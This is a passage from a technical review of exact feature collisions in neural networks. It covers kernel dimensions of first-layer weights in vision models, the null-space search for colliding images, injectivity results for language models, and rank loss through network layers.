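The same condition holds for nonlinear networks. The preprint argued that a network with more inputs than outputs must have a layer that reduces the dimension, and that Lemma 3 then gives a collision. The conclusion is right, but it does not follow from the lemma. The journal version instead uses Brouwer's invariance of domain, a theorem of topology. The theorem states that a continuous injective map from an open region of n-dimensional space into n-dimensional space has an open image, meaning that every point of the image has a small ball around it that lies entirely in the image.

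A continuous network that maps 150,528 pixel values to 1,000 logits must have collisions. If it had none, appending 149,528 zeros to each list of logits would give a continuous, injective map from 150,528 dimensions to 150,528 dimensions, and its set of outputs should contain a 150,528-dimensional ball. But it can't contain one, because every output ends in 149,528 zeros.

The argument also works for pictures within any small region, so there are colliding pairs everywhere. Around almost every picture, a ReLU network such as ResNet acts as a matrix with 1,000 rows plus a constant. This matrix has a kernel of at least 149,528 dimensions, even if the network's first layer is injective, so small changes to the picture in at least that many independent directions leave the output the same.

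The repaired form of the preprint's claim is that any layer with fewer outputs than the whole network has inputs causes collisions, provided that nothing bypasses it. Ozbulak and colleagues mention autoencoders and U-Nets. The argument applies to autoencoders, which compress a picture through a narrow layer and then rebuild it at full size. It needs more care for U-Nets, because a standard U-Net has connections that carry features around its narrowest layer.

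Weight layers, ReLU, pooling and attention are all continuous, so the theorem applies to essentially every image classifier, including the most robust models in Bunzel's comparison. It would apply even to a continuous classifier that never made a mistake. The existence of collisions therefore cannot explain why one network is more fragile than another. Collisions might still limit the robustness of all networks, but that would depend on which images collide, and the theorem does not show which ones do.

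### Do wider networks collide more?

Networks that all have collisions might still differ in the number or closeness of those collisions. Ozbulak and colleagues argue that wider networks are more prone to collisions because larger weight matrices are more likely to have zero as an eigenvalue. They recommend compact networks as a defence.

The preprint supports this with a lemma. Ozbulak and colleagues state that adding a row, or "similarly, a column", to their matrix can never raise the smallest eigenvalue. Each row in their layout is an input, and the lemma is correct for an added input because the old directions are all still available, so the smallest value of ‖Wv‖² cannot go up.

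A column in their layout is an output, and adding one has the reverse effect. If c holds the weights of the new output, ‖Wv‖² becomes ‖Wv‖² + (c·v)² for every v. The added term is never negative, so the smallest eigenvalue cannot fall. In the three-input example, the matrix with rows (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) has a smallest eigenvalue of 0, and adding the output (0, 0, 1) raises it to 1. Widening a network usually means giving its layers more units. For the first matrix, the only one the theorem covers, this adds outputs but no inputs, because the size of the picture fixes the number of inputs.

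In the journal version, Ozbulak and colleagues repeat the claim and support it with a different lemma, about random matrices, in the supplement. They state that the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix with independent standard normal entries tends to zero as the matrix grows. Their proof uses a result by Alan Edelman for square matrices. They acknowledge this restriction and write that the argument "can be extended to the non-square case", but don't give the extension.

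The lemma needs no extension when there are fewer outputs than inputs, because the smallest eigenvalue is then zero at every size. It is false when the ratio of outputs to inputs is fixed above one. Rudelson and Vershynin (2008), in *The smallest singular value of a random rectangular matrix*, give the known limit for a matrix with N outputs and n inputs. When both numbers are large, the smallest singular value is close to √N − √n, and its square is the smallest eigenvalue here. If N is twice n, the smallest eigenvalue is about (√2 − 1)² n, or 0.17n, so it grows in proportion to the number of inputs. The table compares the three cases, using the median of Edelman's distribution for square matrices.

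| Outputs compared with inputs | Smallest eigenvalue, 100 inputs | Smallest eigenvalue, 1,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Half as many | 0 | 0 |
| Equally many | about 0.003 | about 0.0003 |
| Twice as many | about 17 | about 172 |

Real networks usually start training with smaller weights than these, so that the outputs don't grow with the number of inputs. Dividing every weight by √n divides the eigenvalues by n. With twice as many outputs as inputs, the smallest eigenvalue then stays near 0.17 at both sizes instead of growing. This matches the nonzero limit that Han (2024) quotes for any fixed ratio above one in *The smallest singular value for rectangular random matrices with Lévy entries*.

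The width claim therefore holds for added inputs and for square random matrices, but not for added outputs. Trained weights are not random, so these limits don't establish how a particular network behaves. But ViT-Large has more outputs in its first matrix than ViT-Base, and its measured kernel is smaller.

### The null-space search

The theorem also gives a method, which Ozbulak and colleagues call the null-space search, for making colliding pictures. The search computes a basis for the kernel of the first weight matrix, picks a basis vector φ, multiplies it by a number β and adds the result to the picture. Unlike the searches by Li and colleagues, it needs no optimisation or target picture, only the first layer's weights. It doesn't use labels, so it works equally well for networks that outline or locate objects.

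If the first layer cuts the picture into separate patches, each patch can receive its own kernel vector and multiplier, and some patches can remain unchanged. Ozbulak and colleagues show examples for ViT-Base as a classifier and for MobileNet-V3 as a segmentation network, which labels every pixel. The object stays recognisable when the multipliers are small, so a user would want the network to keep the label. Large multipliers turn the picture into noise, but the network still returns the original label with the original confidence.

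The line of colliding inputs is endless, but only a short piece of it consists of pictures, and the most extreme examples lie outside that piece. In the supplement, Ozbulak and colleagues start from β = 8 and double it repeatedly, to 2,048 and beyond, without changing ResNet-50's prediction. If φ has length 1, as computed basis vectors normally do, its 147 entries have a typical size of 0.08, so multiplying by 2,048 produces changes of about 170 in colour values that should run from 0 to 1. A picture file could not store the result, and clipping the values to that range would generally destroy the collision.

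Rounding also makes the collisions slightly inexact, because a computer can find φ only to the precision of its arithmetic. In the preprint, Ozbulak and colleagues put the error in Wφ at up to about 10⁻⁷ in single precision and 10⁻¹⁵ in double precision, and warned that later layers might enlarge it. They later tested ResNet-50 on inputs built from 84 kernel vectors and reported that the largest outputs of the first layer and the later blocks stayed below 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁴. The error grows with β. In single precision, a multiplier of 2,048 raises it from 10⁻⁷ to 2 × 10⁻⁴, which is still too small to change most labels.

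A colliding picture works only for the network whose kernel was used to make it. All ResNets have a first layer of the same shape, so their kernel vectors have the same length and are directly comparable. Ozbulak and colleagues compared ResNets, including adversarially trained ones, and found no kernel vector that any two shared.

### What colliding copies add to an attack

The null-space search preserves a picture's label, so it doesn't produce a wrong one by itself. To get colliding adversarial examples, Ozbulak and colleagues first run an ordinary attack, which turns x into a misclassified picture x′, and then add βφ to x′. (Their printed formula adds x′ twice, evidently by mistake.) The new picture has the same wrong logits as x′. They demonstrate this for a classifier and a segmentation network, choosing multipliers that keep the total change within the attack's ℓ∞ limit. They base their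 conclusion that collisions worsen the adversarial risk on the countless adversarial examples that can be made this way.

The copies exist, although the budget restricts them. Ordinary ℓ∞ attacks often push many pixels to the limit, and a kernel vector can move those pixels only back towards the original. But an attacker who has x′ already has countless alternatives, because if the wrong class has the largest logit by some margin, then by continuity that logit stays largest for every picture in a small ball around x′. The ball has all 150,528 dimensions of the input, many more than the kernel of a first layer would contribute.

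Unlike those neighbours, the kernel copies have exactly the same logits, and they sometimes lie much further away. These differences don't obviously help an attacker. A detector that inspects the features after the first layer catches either all the copies or none, because those features are identical. A filter that compares files with a list of known attacks would miss the copies, but it would also miss an attack altered by slight random noise. A detector that examines the pixels is a more plausible target, because the attacker could use the kernel to disguise the pattern left by the attack. Ozbulak and colleagues did not test this.

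The kernel also doesn't help an attacker find a first adversarial example under an ℓ2 budget. Any change δ splits into a part inside the kernel and a part perpendicular to it. The kernel part adds length without affecting the output, so removing it gives the same wrong label with a shorter change. The shortest successful attack therefore has no kernel component, if we ignore the limits on pixel values. For example, if the matrix has rows (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the change (2, 0, 0) has the same effect as (1, 1, 0), which is almost a third shorter.

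Under an ℓ∞ budget, adding a kernel vector can help the attacker a little. Suppose a layer computes 2a + b, and the attacker wants to raise the result by 3. The shortest change is (1.2, 0.6). Adding the kernel vector (−0.2, 0.4) gives (1, 1), which has the same effect but a smaller largest entry. Ordinary ℓ∞ attacks already benefit from this, because they tend to move every pixel by the same amount.

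A kernel could still cause an adversarial example by hiding a difference between classes, as with the ten ignored coordinates in the two-spheres example. Copying an existing adversarial example doesn't show that this has happened. Ozbulak and colleagues don't report robust accuracy for any model, and they plan to study later whether networks with higher nullity are easier to attack.

### Similarity scores and saliency maps

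Collisions are a more definite problem for tools that use a network's features to judge pictures. One such tool, LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), scores how different two pictures look by comparing their features inside a trained network, with 0 meaning no difference. An older measure, PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio), compares pixels directly, and a lower value means a larger difference.

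Ozbulak and colleagues computed PSNR and LPIPS for 100 pictures and their colliding versions at several values of β. PSNR fell as β rose, because each doubling of β quadruples the mean squared difference and lowers PSNR by about 6 decibels. By LPIPS, every pair was identical, even when the added pattern was strong. This follows from the construction as long as the kernel vectors come from the network that LPIPS uses. A score based on a different network would normally register the change. Using LPIPS to limit how far an attack may alter a picture therefore puts no bound on changes along the kernel.

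A second case is saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that influenced the label and which people use to check a network's reasoning. In the preprint, Ozbulak and colleagues said that two popular methods, Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients, would give the same map for colliding pictures. They corrected this in the journal version. Methods that only run the network forwards, such as Score-CAM, give the same result for both pictures, but for methods that use gradients, the result depends on the layer the map describes. In a test on ResNet-50 with an unrecognisable colliding picture, the Grad-CAM maps agreed at the four later stages and differed at the first layer.

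The difference at the first layer is puzzling, because Grad-CAM combines a layer's output with the gradient of the class score with respect to that output, and both are equal for an exact collision at that layer. The correction is right about Integrated Gradients, which multiplies an averaged gradient by pixel values that differ between the two pictures. But a plain map of the gradient with respect to the pixels is the same for both pictures, because the first layer passes the same gradient back through the same weights. Someone relying on such a map could see a sensible explanation for a picture that shows nothing recognisable.

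### Whole-number pixels

All the arguments from dimension assume that inputs can vary continuously, but a stored picture has only 256 levels for each colour value. Suppose a picture has two pixels with whole-number values a and b, and a layer computes a + √2·b. The kernel contains (√2, −1), so real-valued inputs that differ by a multiple of it collide. Two different stored pictures never collide, because their values differ by whole numbers and √2 is irrational. A kernel therefore guarantees exact collisions between real-valued inputs, but stored pictures may collide only approximately.

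On a computer, many pictures must collide exactly at the logits, because there are far more possible pictures than possible outputs. A picture with 150,528 values of 8 bits each has 1,204,224 bits, while 1,000 logits of 32 bits each have 32,000. Almost all possible pictures are meaningless noise, and this counting argument doesn't show how to find a pair that collides.

Over the real numbers, finding a kernel vector takes only routine linear algebra, but with discrete inputs, finding a collision may be very hard even when one must exist. In *Are Neural Networks Collision Resistant?* (2025), Benedetti, Bogdanov and colleagues studied a single layer that multiplies a list of +1s and −1s by a random matrix and passes each result through a square wave, which returns +1 or −1. They conjecture that for some settings with fewer outputs than inputs, no efficient algorithm can find two clearly different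 inputs that collide. Two algorithms they tried stopped working before reaching those settings. The difficulty depends heavily on the activation function. *Collision Resistance of Single-Layer Neural Nets* (2026) gives an efficient algorithm for finding collisions when the activation becomes constant above some value and the layer has few enough outputs relative to its inputs.

### Language models

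A language model reads a prompt as a sequence of discrete tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. In October 2025, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that prompts essentially never collide in decoder-only Transformers, the usual kind of language model. A collision here means that two different prompts produce the same last-token state, the list of numbers from which the model predicts the next token.

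The layer with two whole-number pixels also illustrates the idea of the proof. If √2 is replaced with a weight t drawn at random from a continuous distribution, the inputs (a, b) and (a′, b′), with b ≠ b′, collide only if t = (a − a′)/(b′ − b). Each such pair therefore rules out one value of t. With 256 levels per pixel there are finitely many pairs, so a random t avoids all the ruled-out values with probability one. If a and b could be any real numbers, every t would make some pair collide.

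Nikolaou and colleagues show that, for any two different prompts, the squared distance between a Transformer's last-token states is a real-analytic function of the weights, which is a strong form of smoothness. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which a random draw from a continuous distribution hits with probability zero. They rule out the first possibility by constructing weights that separate the two prompts. Since the vocabulary and the maximum prompt length are finite, there are finitely many pairs of prompts, so a randomly initialised model separates them all with probability one. Finally, they show that gradient descent cannot concentrate a continuous distribution of weights on the set that causes collisions, so the prompts stay separated with probability one after any finite number of training steps.

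The theorem doesn't contradict invariance of domain. If a model represents each token by d numbers, a two-token prompt enters as 2d numbers, but the last-token state has only d. If the input numbers could vary continuously, collisions would therefore be unavoidable in the same model. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) similarly describes Transformers as not invertible in the strict sense, but invertible once the inputs are restricted to language.

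To test the theorem, Nikolaou and colleagues ran 100,000 prompts from four collections of text and code through six models and compared about 5 billion pairs of last-token states. They counted any distance below 10⁻⁶ as a collision and found none. The smallest distance in Llama-3.1-8B was 0.001 after the first layer and 0.620 after the last. For two smaller models, they also took the ten prompts with the closest states and added every possible next token to each. This gave more than 343 billion pairs per model, with no collisions. They also found none when they stored the weights of several models at lower precision, down to 4 bits.

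They also wrote an algorithm, SipIt, that recovers a prompt from a model's internal states by testing candidate tokens one position at a time. It recovered all 100 test prompts of 20 tokens exactly from GPT-2 Small, in 28 seconds on average. The algorithm needs the states at every position, not just the last.

A month later, von Strauss (2025) refined the result and set out its limits in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*. The proof treats weights as real numbers and training as a smooth process, and does not cover clipping or low-precision updates. Von Strauss also rounded activations instead of weights. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 8-bit rounding caused no collisions on a set drawn from 100,000 texts, but 4-bit rounding caused 1,713 colliding pairs, mostly in the deeper layers. Rounding causes no collisions as long as its step is smaller than the smallest distance between two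 states divided by the square root of their dimension.

*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, published in September 2026, extends the theorem to the probabilities that a model assigns to the next token, under the same assumptions. Extending the theorem to pictures is harder. Nikolaou and colleagues list vision Transformers as an open problem, and their proof does not cover ReLU networks because ReLU is not analytic. Two inputs that leave every unit of a ReLU layer inactive still collide after a small change to the weights, so the weights that cause collisions do not form a set of measure zero. *QuoVLA* (2026), which concerns models that turn pictures and instructions into robot actions, does apply the theorem to pictures combined with text, but it first assumes that the step converting them into the language model's input is injective on the inputs considered.

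## What was measured in popular architectures, and what it means for whole images

The null-space search starts from a nonzero kernel vector of the first weight matrix, so it works only on networks where such a vector exists. In *Exact Feature Collisions in Neural Networks*, Ozbulak and colleagues surveyed 19 trained vision models: ten classifiers, five segmentation networks and four networks that locate objects. They found such a vector in 15 of the 19.

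### What the survey counts

They computed the nullity of every weight matrix in each model, treating each convolutional layer as one matrix that maps a single window to its outputs. For each model, they report how many matrices have a nontrivial kernel, how many have fewer outputs than inputs, the total nullity, and the nullity of the first matrix.

The table covers nine of the ten classifiers. It splits each first-layer nullity into the minimum required by the matrix's shape and the remainder, which comes from the trained values. DenseNet-121 and Inception-V3 are convolutional networks, and the DeiT models are vision transformers designed to need less training data.

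| Model | Share of matrices with a kernel | First matrix, inputs → outputs | Forced nullity | Measured nullity | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 100% | 363 → 64 | 299 | 299 | 0 |
| VGG-16 | 93% | 27 → 64 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ResNet-50 | 66% | 147 → 64 | 83 | 84 | 1 |
| DenseNet-121 | 100% | 147 → 64 | 83 | 85 | 2 |
| Inception-V3 | 96% | 27 → 32 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ViT-Base | 36% | 768 → 768 | 0 | 13 | 13 |
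| ViT-Large | 47% | 768 → 1,024 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DeiT-Tiny | 30% | 768 → 192 | 576 | 576 | 0 |
| DeiT-Base | 32% | 768 → 768 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Training accounts for very little of the total nullity across all layers. ResNet-50 has 33 matrices with fewer outputs than inputs, and their shapes force a total nullity of 40,683. The measured total is 40,701, so the trained values contribute only 18. For VGG-16, the shapes force 53,336 out of 53,357, and a single matrix, which turns 25,088 numbers into 4,096, supplies two fifths of that.

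Ozbulak and colleagues suggest that these totals and shares might serve as a benchmark of adversarial risk. But they depend almost entirely on layer shapes, so they would barely differ between two networks of the same design, even if one were much easier to attack.

The shares also overstate how much convolutional networks discard. A typical later layer uses windows of 3 by 3 positions, with c numbers (channels) per position in both the input and the output. Its window matrix maps 9c numbers to c, so it has a forced nullity of 8c. But if the window moves one position at a time, the layer as a whole outputs as many numbers as it receives, because the windows overlap and each input number is counted in nine of them.

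The shares are lower in ViT-Base because its matrices work on one patch at a time, without overlap. Twelve of the matrices, one in each block, have fewer outputs than inputs, turning 3,072 numbers into 768. They account for 27,648 of the model's 27,665 kernel dimensions. All twelve are inside branches that a shortcut connection bypasses, so their kernels don't by themselves make images collide.

### Two entries that cannot be right

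The survey lists a first-layer nullity of 72 for RetinaNet, an object detector, but this is probably a misprint. The common version of RetinaNet begins with ResNet-50's first layer, which turns 147 numbers into 64, so that layer's nullity is at least 83. The rest of the row fits that version, whose forced nullities add up to 72,828, including the 83, close to the survey's total of 72,845.

The survey gives MobileNet-V3 a first-layer nullity of 84, which is too high. The layer turns 3-by-3 windows of 27 numbers into 16, so its nullity must lie between 11 and 27. Lite R-ASPP, a segmentation network built on MobileNet-V3, appears with the expected 11. The MobileNet-V3 row seems to be mislabeled, because its figures closely match those of DeepLabV3, another segmentation network, in its ResNet-50 version. That network has 63 weight matrices, of which 42 have fewer outputs than inputs, and these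 force a total nullity of at least 110,249. The row lists 42 such matrices, a share of 66%, and a total of 110,267.

### What counts as zero

The remainders in the table also depend on a numerical threshold. Computers store weights with limited precision, and tiny random errors give almost any matrix full rank. Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Rank Diminishing in Deep Neural Networks*, therefore use a numerical rank. The singular values of a matrix are the factors by which it stretches a certain set of perpendicular directions, and the numerical rank counts those that are at least ε times the largest one. (This ε is a tolerance and has nothing to do with the perturbation budget.)

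The matrix with rows (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0.001) has singular values 1, 1 and 0.001. Its rank is 3 and its nullity is 0 with a tolerance of 0.0001, but a tolerance of 0.01 changes them to 2 and 1. Common software sets the tolerance by multiplying the precision of the number format by the longer side of the matrix. For a 768-by-768 matrix in single precision, the tolerance is 768 × 1.19 × 10⁻⁷, or about 0.00009.

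Ozbulak and colleagues don't state their threshold, which doesn't affect the forced part of the nullity but can affect the rest. Liu, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Approximate Nullspace Augmented Finetuning for Robust Vision Transformers*, measured the first matrices of eight vision transformers. Seven of the eight nullities equal the forced value. The exception is ViT-Base with 16-pixel patches, whose nullity they put at 2, not 13. A different threshold or different trained weights could explain the gap.

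The nullity depends on the weights as well as the layer's shape. Among ordinary networks whose first layer has the same shape as ResNet-50's, the measured nullity ranges from 83 for Mask R-CNN to 91 for UNet, a segmentation network whose totals fit a version built on ResNet-34. The name "ResNet-50" doesn't identify a single set of weights, since PyTorch distributes two, with accuracies of 76.130% and 80.858%.

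ResNet-50's one extra dimension doesn't seem to be a product of the threshold, because the outputs were practically zero for all 84 kernel vectors that Ozbulak and colleagues tested, including the extra one. This would happen if training had shrunk all the weights of one filter to nearly zero. Something similar may occur in deeper layers. *CNN Filter DB* (2022), a collection of 1.4 billion trained filters, includes a ResNet-18 whose filters become sparser and less diverse with depth.

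### Separate patches: a kernel vector is a change to a picture

Since a vision transformer's patches don't overlap, their nullities simply add up over the picture. DeiT-Tiny has 196 patches with 576 directions each:

196 × 576 = 112,896 out of 150,528

Three quarters of the 150,528 independent directions in which an image can change have no effect on DeiT-Tiny's output. This matches the size of the first layer, which outputs only 196 × 192 = 37,632 numbers and so discards 150,528 − 37,632 = 112,896 directions. The total is the same for ViT-Base with 32-pixel patches, which has 49 patches with 2,304 discarded directions each.

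With 16-pixel patches, ViT-Base has far fewer null directions. The nullity of 13 gives 2,548, or 1.7% of the total, and the nullity of 2 gives 392. ViT-Large has none at this layer.

Pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, which limits how far an image can move along these directions. A kernel vector of length 1 with 768 entries has a typical entry of 0.036, and its largest entry may be three or four times that. On a mid-grey patch, where each value can change by 0.5 in either direction, the vector can therefore be scaled by about 4. The typical change is then 0.14, or 37 of the 255 colour steps, about nine times the usual ImageNet budget of four steps.

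A pure white patch leaves much less room, since its values can only fall. If the layer measures average brightness in any form, no kernel vector only darkens the patch. If the multiplier is too large for the patch, the values must be clipped, which generally destroys the collision.

Rounding adds much less error than the kernel change. Storing the result in 255 steps moves each value by at most 0.002, which gives an error of length 0.03 over a whole patch, compared with 4 for the kernel change. The stored pictures collide only approximately, but the error is no larger than the rounding error in any ordinary picture file.

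### Overlapping windows: usually it is not

To see what overlap does, suppose a filter with weights (1, 3, 1) moves along a row of numbers one step at a time. Its window matrix has three inputs, one output and a nullity of 2. The vector (1, 0, −1) is in the kernel, since 1 + 0 − 1 = 0.

To make the next window zero as well, the numbers 0, −1 and c must satisfy 0 − 3 + c = 0, so c = 3. Continuing in this way gives

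1, 0, −1, 3, −8, 21, −55, …

Each number is about 2.6 times as large as the one before, with the opposite sign. If the end of the row joins its beginning, the pattern can't return to its starting value, so the row as a whole has no kernel, even though every window has a two-dimensional one.

With weights (1, 2, 1), the window matrix again has nullity 2, but now one pattern survives. The row 1, −1, 1, −1, … gives 1 − 2 + 1 = 0 in every window, provided the row has even length.

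Testing a filter on waves is a systematic way to find such patterns. A filter that moves one step at a time can change a wave's height and position but not its frequency. At frequency ω, the filter (1, 3, 1) multiplies the height by 3 + 2 cos ω, which is never below 1. The filter (1, 2, 1) multiplies it by 2 + 2 cos ω, which is zero for the highest-frequency wave, the alternating row.

Sedghi, Gupta and Long (2018), in *The Singular Values of Convolutional Layers*, prove the general version for images with several channels. At each frequency, the layer multiplies the heights of the waves in its input channels by a small matrix. This matrix has a column for each input channel and a row for each output channel, and its entries are the Fourier transforms of the filters at that frequency. The singular values of the whole layer are those of all the small matrices together, so the layer has a kernel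 exactly when at least one of the small matrices does.

Sedghi and colleagues also warn against substituting the window matrix for the layer, because the largest singular value often differs considerably between the two. The row examples show that the zero singular values can differ as well.

Their theorem assumes a step of one, while ResNet-50's first layer moves two pixels at a time. This needs only a rearrangement. Splitting the picture into four smaller pictures (odd or even rows, odd or even columns) turns 224 × 224 pixels with 3 channels into 112 × 112 positions with 12 channels. On these, the layer moves one step at a time. The test then has 112 × 112 = 12,544 frequencies, each with 12 unknowns and 64 equations:

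nullity of the layer = sum over all frequencies of (12 − rank of the 64-by-12 matrix)

The picture contains 12,544 × 12 = 150,528 numbers, and the layer's output contains 12,544 × 64 = 802,816. The layer returns more than five times as many numbers as it receives, so its shape doesn't force any collisions.

For any first layer that moves s pixels at a time over a colour picture, there are 3s² unknowns at each frequency, regardless of the window size.

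| First layer | Step | Forced nullity of the window matrix | Unknowns per frequency | Equations per frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 64 |
| Inception-V3 | 2 | 0 | 12 | 32 |
| ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 | 2 | 83 | 12 | 64 |
| AlexNet | 4 | 299 | 48 | 64 |
| DeiT-Tiny | 16 | 576 | 768 | 192 |

Of these models, only DeiT-Tiny has more unknowns than equations, so only its first layer must make images collide. AlexNet's figure of 299 does not show whether whole images collide.

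If a layer sends a change to the whole image to zero, every window of that change is in the kernel of the layer's window matrix. VGG-16, Inception-V3 and ViT-Large therefore have no collisions at the first layer, because the kernels of their first window matrices contain only zero.

Even when the shape of the filters doesn't force a kernel, the trained weights could still produce one, as (1, 2, 1) does, or shrink some patterns to almost nothing. Checking this for ResNet-50 would require the singular values of 12,544 small matrices, which are easy to compute, but Ozbulak and colleagues don't report them. *LFA applied to CNNs* (2025) gives a faster method for such calculations, which can also produce the patterns themselves.

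Real layers usually pad the image with zeros instead of wrapping around, so the Fourier result is slightly inaccurate near the borders. *Asymptotic Singular Value Distribution of Linear Convolutional Layers* (2020) offers a correction. The comparison of 150,528 inputs with 802,816 outputs holds with either kind of padding.

### What the ResNet-50 experiment tested

For convolutional layers, Ozbulak and colleagues add the same kernel vector φ to every row of their table of windows. An image can change in this way only if overlapping windows change each shared pixel by the same amount. With a step of two, φ would have to repeat every two pixels in both directions, which an ordinary kernel vector doesn't do. Such a φ has only 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 free numbers out of 147, and they must still satisfy 64 equations.

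The supplement describes the pictures differently, as single vectors "put into the form of an image by repetition". If this means laying 7-by-7 tiles side by side, the windows move two pixels at a time and so cover all 49 shifted versions of the tile, only one of which is φ. For the first layer to map the tiled picture to zero, φ would have to satisfy 49 × 64 = 3,136 equations instead of 64.

The outputs, at most 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ for all 84 vectors, are what one would expect from multiplying the table of windows by the weights. They confirm that the vectors are in the window matrix's kernel, but not that a picture with those windows exists. The 2022 preprint explicitly compares sizes using the expanded table, which for ResNet-50 has 12,544 × 147 = 1,843,968 entries, about twelve times as many as the picture has numbers.

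The values for the later blocks are harder to interpret. ResNet-50 adds a constant to each channel after every convolution, so even an all-zero input normally gives later outputs far above 10⁻¹⁴. The plotted values must be differences between two outputs, or come from a network without these constants, but neither is in the description.

The ResNet-50 pictures, and any others made from overlapping windows, may therefore not be exact first-layer collisions. The comparison with LPIPS may also be affected, because the networks that LPIPS normally uses are convolutional. The ViT-Base examples are not affected.

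### Where ResNet-50 first runs out of room

Since ResNet-50 ends in 1,000 logits, its pictures must collide somewhere. The sizes of its main stream show where the shape first forces this.

| Point in ResNet-50 | Shape | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Picture | 224 × 224 × 3 | 150,528 |
| First convolution | 112 × 112 × 64 | 802,816 |
| Max-pooling | 56 × 56 × 64 | 200,704 |
| Stage 1 | 56 × 56 × 256 | 802,816 |
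| Stage 2 | 28 × 28 × 512 | 401,408 |
| Stage 3 | 14 × 14 × 1,024 | 200,704 |
| Stage 4 | 7 × 7 × 2,048 | 100,352 |
| Average pooling | 1 × 1 × 2,048 | 2,048 |
| Logits | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The residual stream has fewer values than the input image only in stage 4, the last stage. Some branches drop below the image's size earlier, but PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.models.resnet* adds each branch's output to a shortcut that carries its own copy of the features forward.

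In the first block of a stage, the shortcut reads only every second position in each direction. At the start of stage 4, it reads 7 × 7 × 1,024 = 50,176 numbers, and the branch narrows to 7 × 7 × 512 = 25,088 before widening again. All 100,352 outputs therefore depend on just 75,264 numbers, half the size of the picture. At the start of stage 3, the same count gives 100,352 + 50,176 = 150,528, which equals the size of the picture, so the layer sizes still don't force features to collide there.

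Collisions may well begin earlier for other reasons. ReLU sets some of the first layer's outputs to zero, and max-pooling then keeps the largest value in each 3-by-3 neighbourhood. Fewer than 200,704 independent numbers remain if two neighbourhoods share their largest value or if all nine values in a neighbourhood are zero, and how many remain depends on the image.

Other architectures drop below the input's 150,528 numbers at different layers. VGG-16 does so at its fourth pooling layer, which outputs 14 × 14 × 512 = 100,352 numbers, and DeiT-Tiny does so at its first layer, which outputs only 37,632. ViT-Base keeps 196 patch vectors of 768 numbers through all its blocks, which is exactly 150,528, plus one more vector for the class. Its shape forces a collision only at the end, when the classifier uses only the class vector.

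### Rank on real pictures

Counting dimensions gives a minimum for the number of lost directions. The actual number near a given picture can be computed from the Jacobian, the matrix that describes how the features respond to very small changes in the input. Its rank is the number of independent directions in which the features respond. Feng and colleagues prove that this rank never rises from one layer to the next, because a product of matrices never has a higher rank than any of its factors.

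For parts of ResNet-50, computing the full Jacobian at a single picture took over 150 gigabytes of memory and several days. The study therefore varied only a central patch of 16 by 16 pixels, which has 768 numbers. A fall in this partial rank guarantees at least as large a fall in the full rank. On ImageNet pictures, the partial rank fell with depth in two ResNets, two transformers and two MLP-Mixers.

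Shortcuts slow the loss of rank. In *Transforming Rank*, Everett (2026) measured effective rank in untrained networks built from a Transformer's feedforward blocks. Effective rank is high when a matrix stretches many directions about equally. With a shortcut around every fourth block, effective rank fell within each group of four blocks and recovered at the shortcut. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because effective rank can rise even when ordinary rank doesn't.

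Trained networks behave similarly. In *Representations Have Trajectories* (2026), which covers 48 training runs of vision transformers on CIFAR-10, the effective rank of the features fell from about 39.7 to 11.3 in nine-block models without shortcuts but stayed much higher in models with shortcuts. Two of the eight nine-block runs without shortcuts ended with features of rank about one and classified no better than chance.

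Feng and colleagues measured how many directions the final classifier needs. They projected the last features onto their principal components, the directions in which the features vary most across the dataset, and found the smallest number that kept 95% of the accuracy. ResNet-50 needs 131 of its 2,048 dimensions, ResNet-18 needs 149 of 512, and a small vision transformer needs 109 of 192. With so few dimensions for a thousand classes, the logits depend on one another in odd ways. For example, a weighted sum of a few other logits, with the largest weight on broccoli, can replace ResNet-50's hamster logit.

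Weights can be simplified to a similar degree. In *Estimating the Effective Rank of Vision Transformers via Low-Rank Factorization* (2025), a ViT-Base kept 85 to 95% of its CIFAR-100 accuracy after retraining with matrices of rank about 16 to 34. This single run shows how little rank the task requires, but not how much the original network discards.

Training also compresses features. *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports that the effective rank of the features falls sharply after a short initial phase, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. It falls further in wider fully connected networks and in deeper ResNets. This somewhat supports the idea that larger networks have more approximate collisions, although the proposed reason, a growing kernel in the first matrix, doesn't explain this result.

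Low-dimensional features are weaker evidence of collisions than a low Jacobian rank, because the images themselves may vary in only a few ways. For example, if a dataset consists of one image at different brightness levels, its features lie on a line even in a network that returns every input unchanged and therefore has no collisions.

The measures of dimension can also conflict. Effective rank reflects how many directions the features spread over, while intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point among them. A helix, for example, extends in three directions but has an intrinsic dimension of one. *IdEst* (2026) finds that better representations tend to have a lower intrinsic dimension and a higher effective rank, so they look more compressed by intrinsic dimension but less compressed by effective rank.

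Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, also prove that intrinsic dimension can't rise from one layer to the next in a network whose layers stretch distances by at most a fixed factor, which covers nearly all common designs. Yet almost all studies report that it rises in a network's early layers and falls later. The usual estimators rely on distances between neighbouring points and greatly underestimate high dimensions. The estimates still rose when Schulte and Rügamer measured each ImageNet class separately in a ResNet-34.

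## 2023: when a collision makes an error unavoidable

A kernel reduces robustness only if an attacker with a limited budget can use the lost directions to give inputs from two classes the same features. Bhagoji, Cullina and Zhao (2023), in *A Theoretical Perspective on the Robustness of Feature Extractors*, made this condition exact. They hold the first layers of a network fixed, allow any classifier on top, and calculate the lowest loss such a classifier could have under attack.

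### Conflicts

Two pictures u and v from different classes conflict under a feature extractor f and a budget ε if an attacker can change u to ũ and v to ṽ, each within the budget, so that f(ũ) = f(ṽ). Any classifier on top of f then gives ũ and ṽ the same label, which is wrong for at least one of them, so at least one of the attacks succeeds. Retraining the layers after f can't prevent this.

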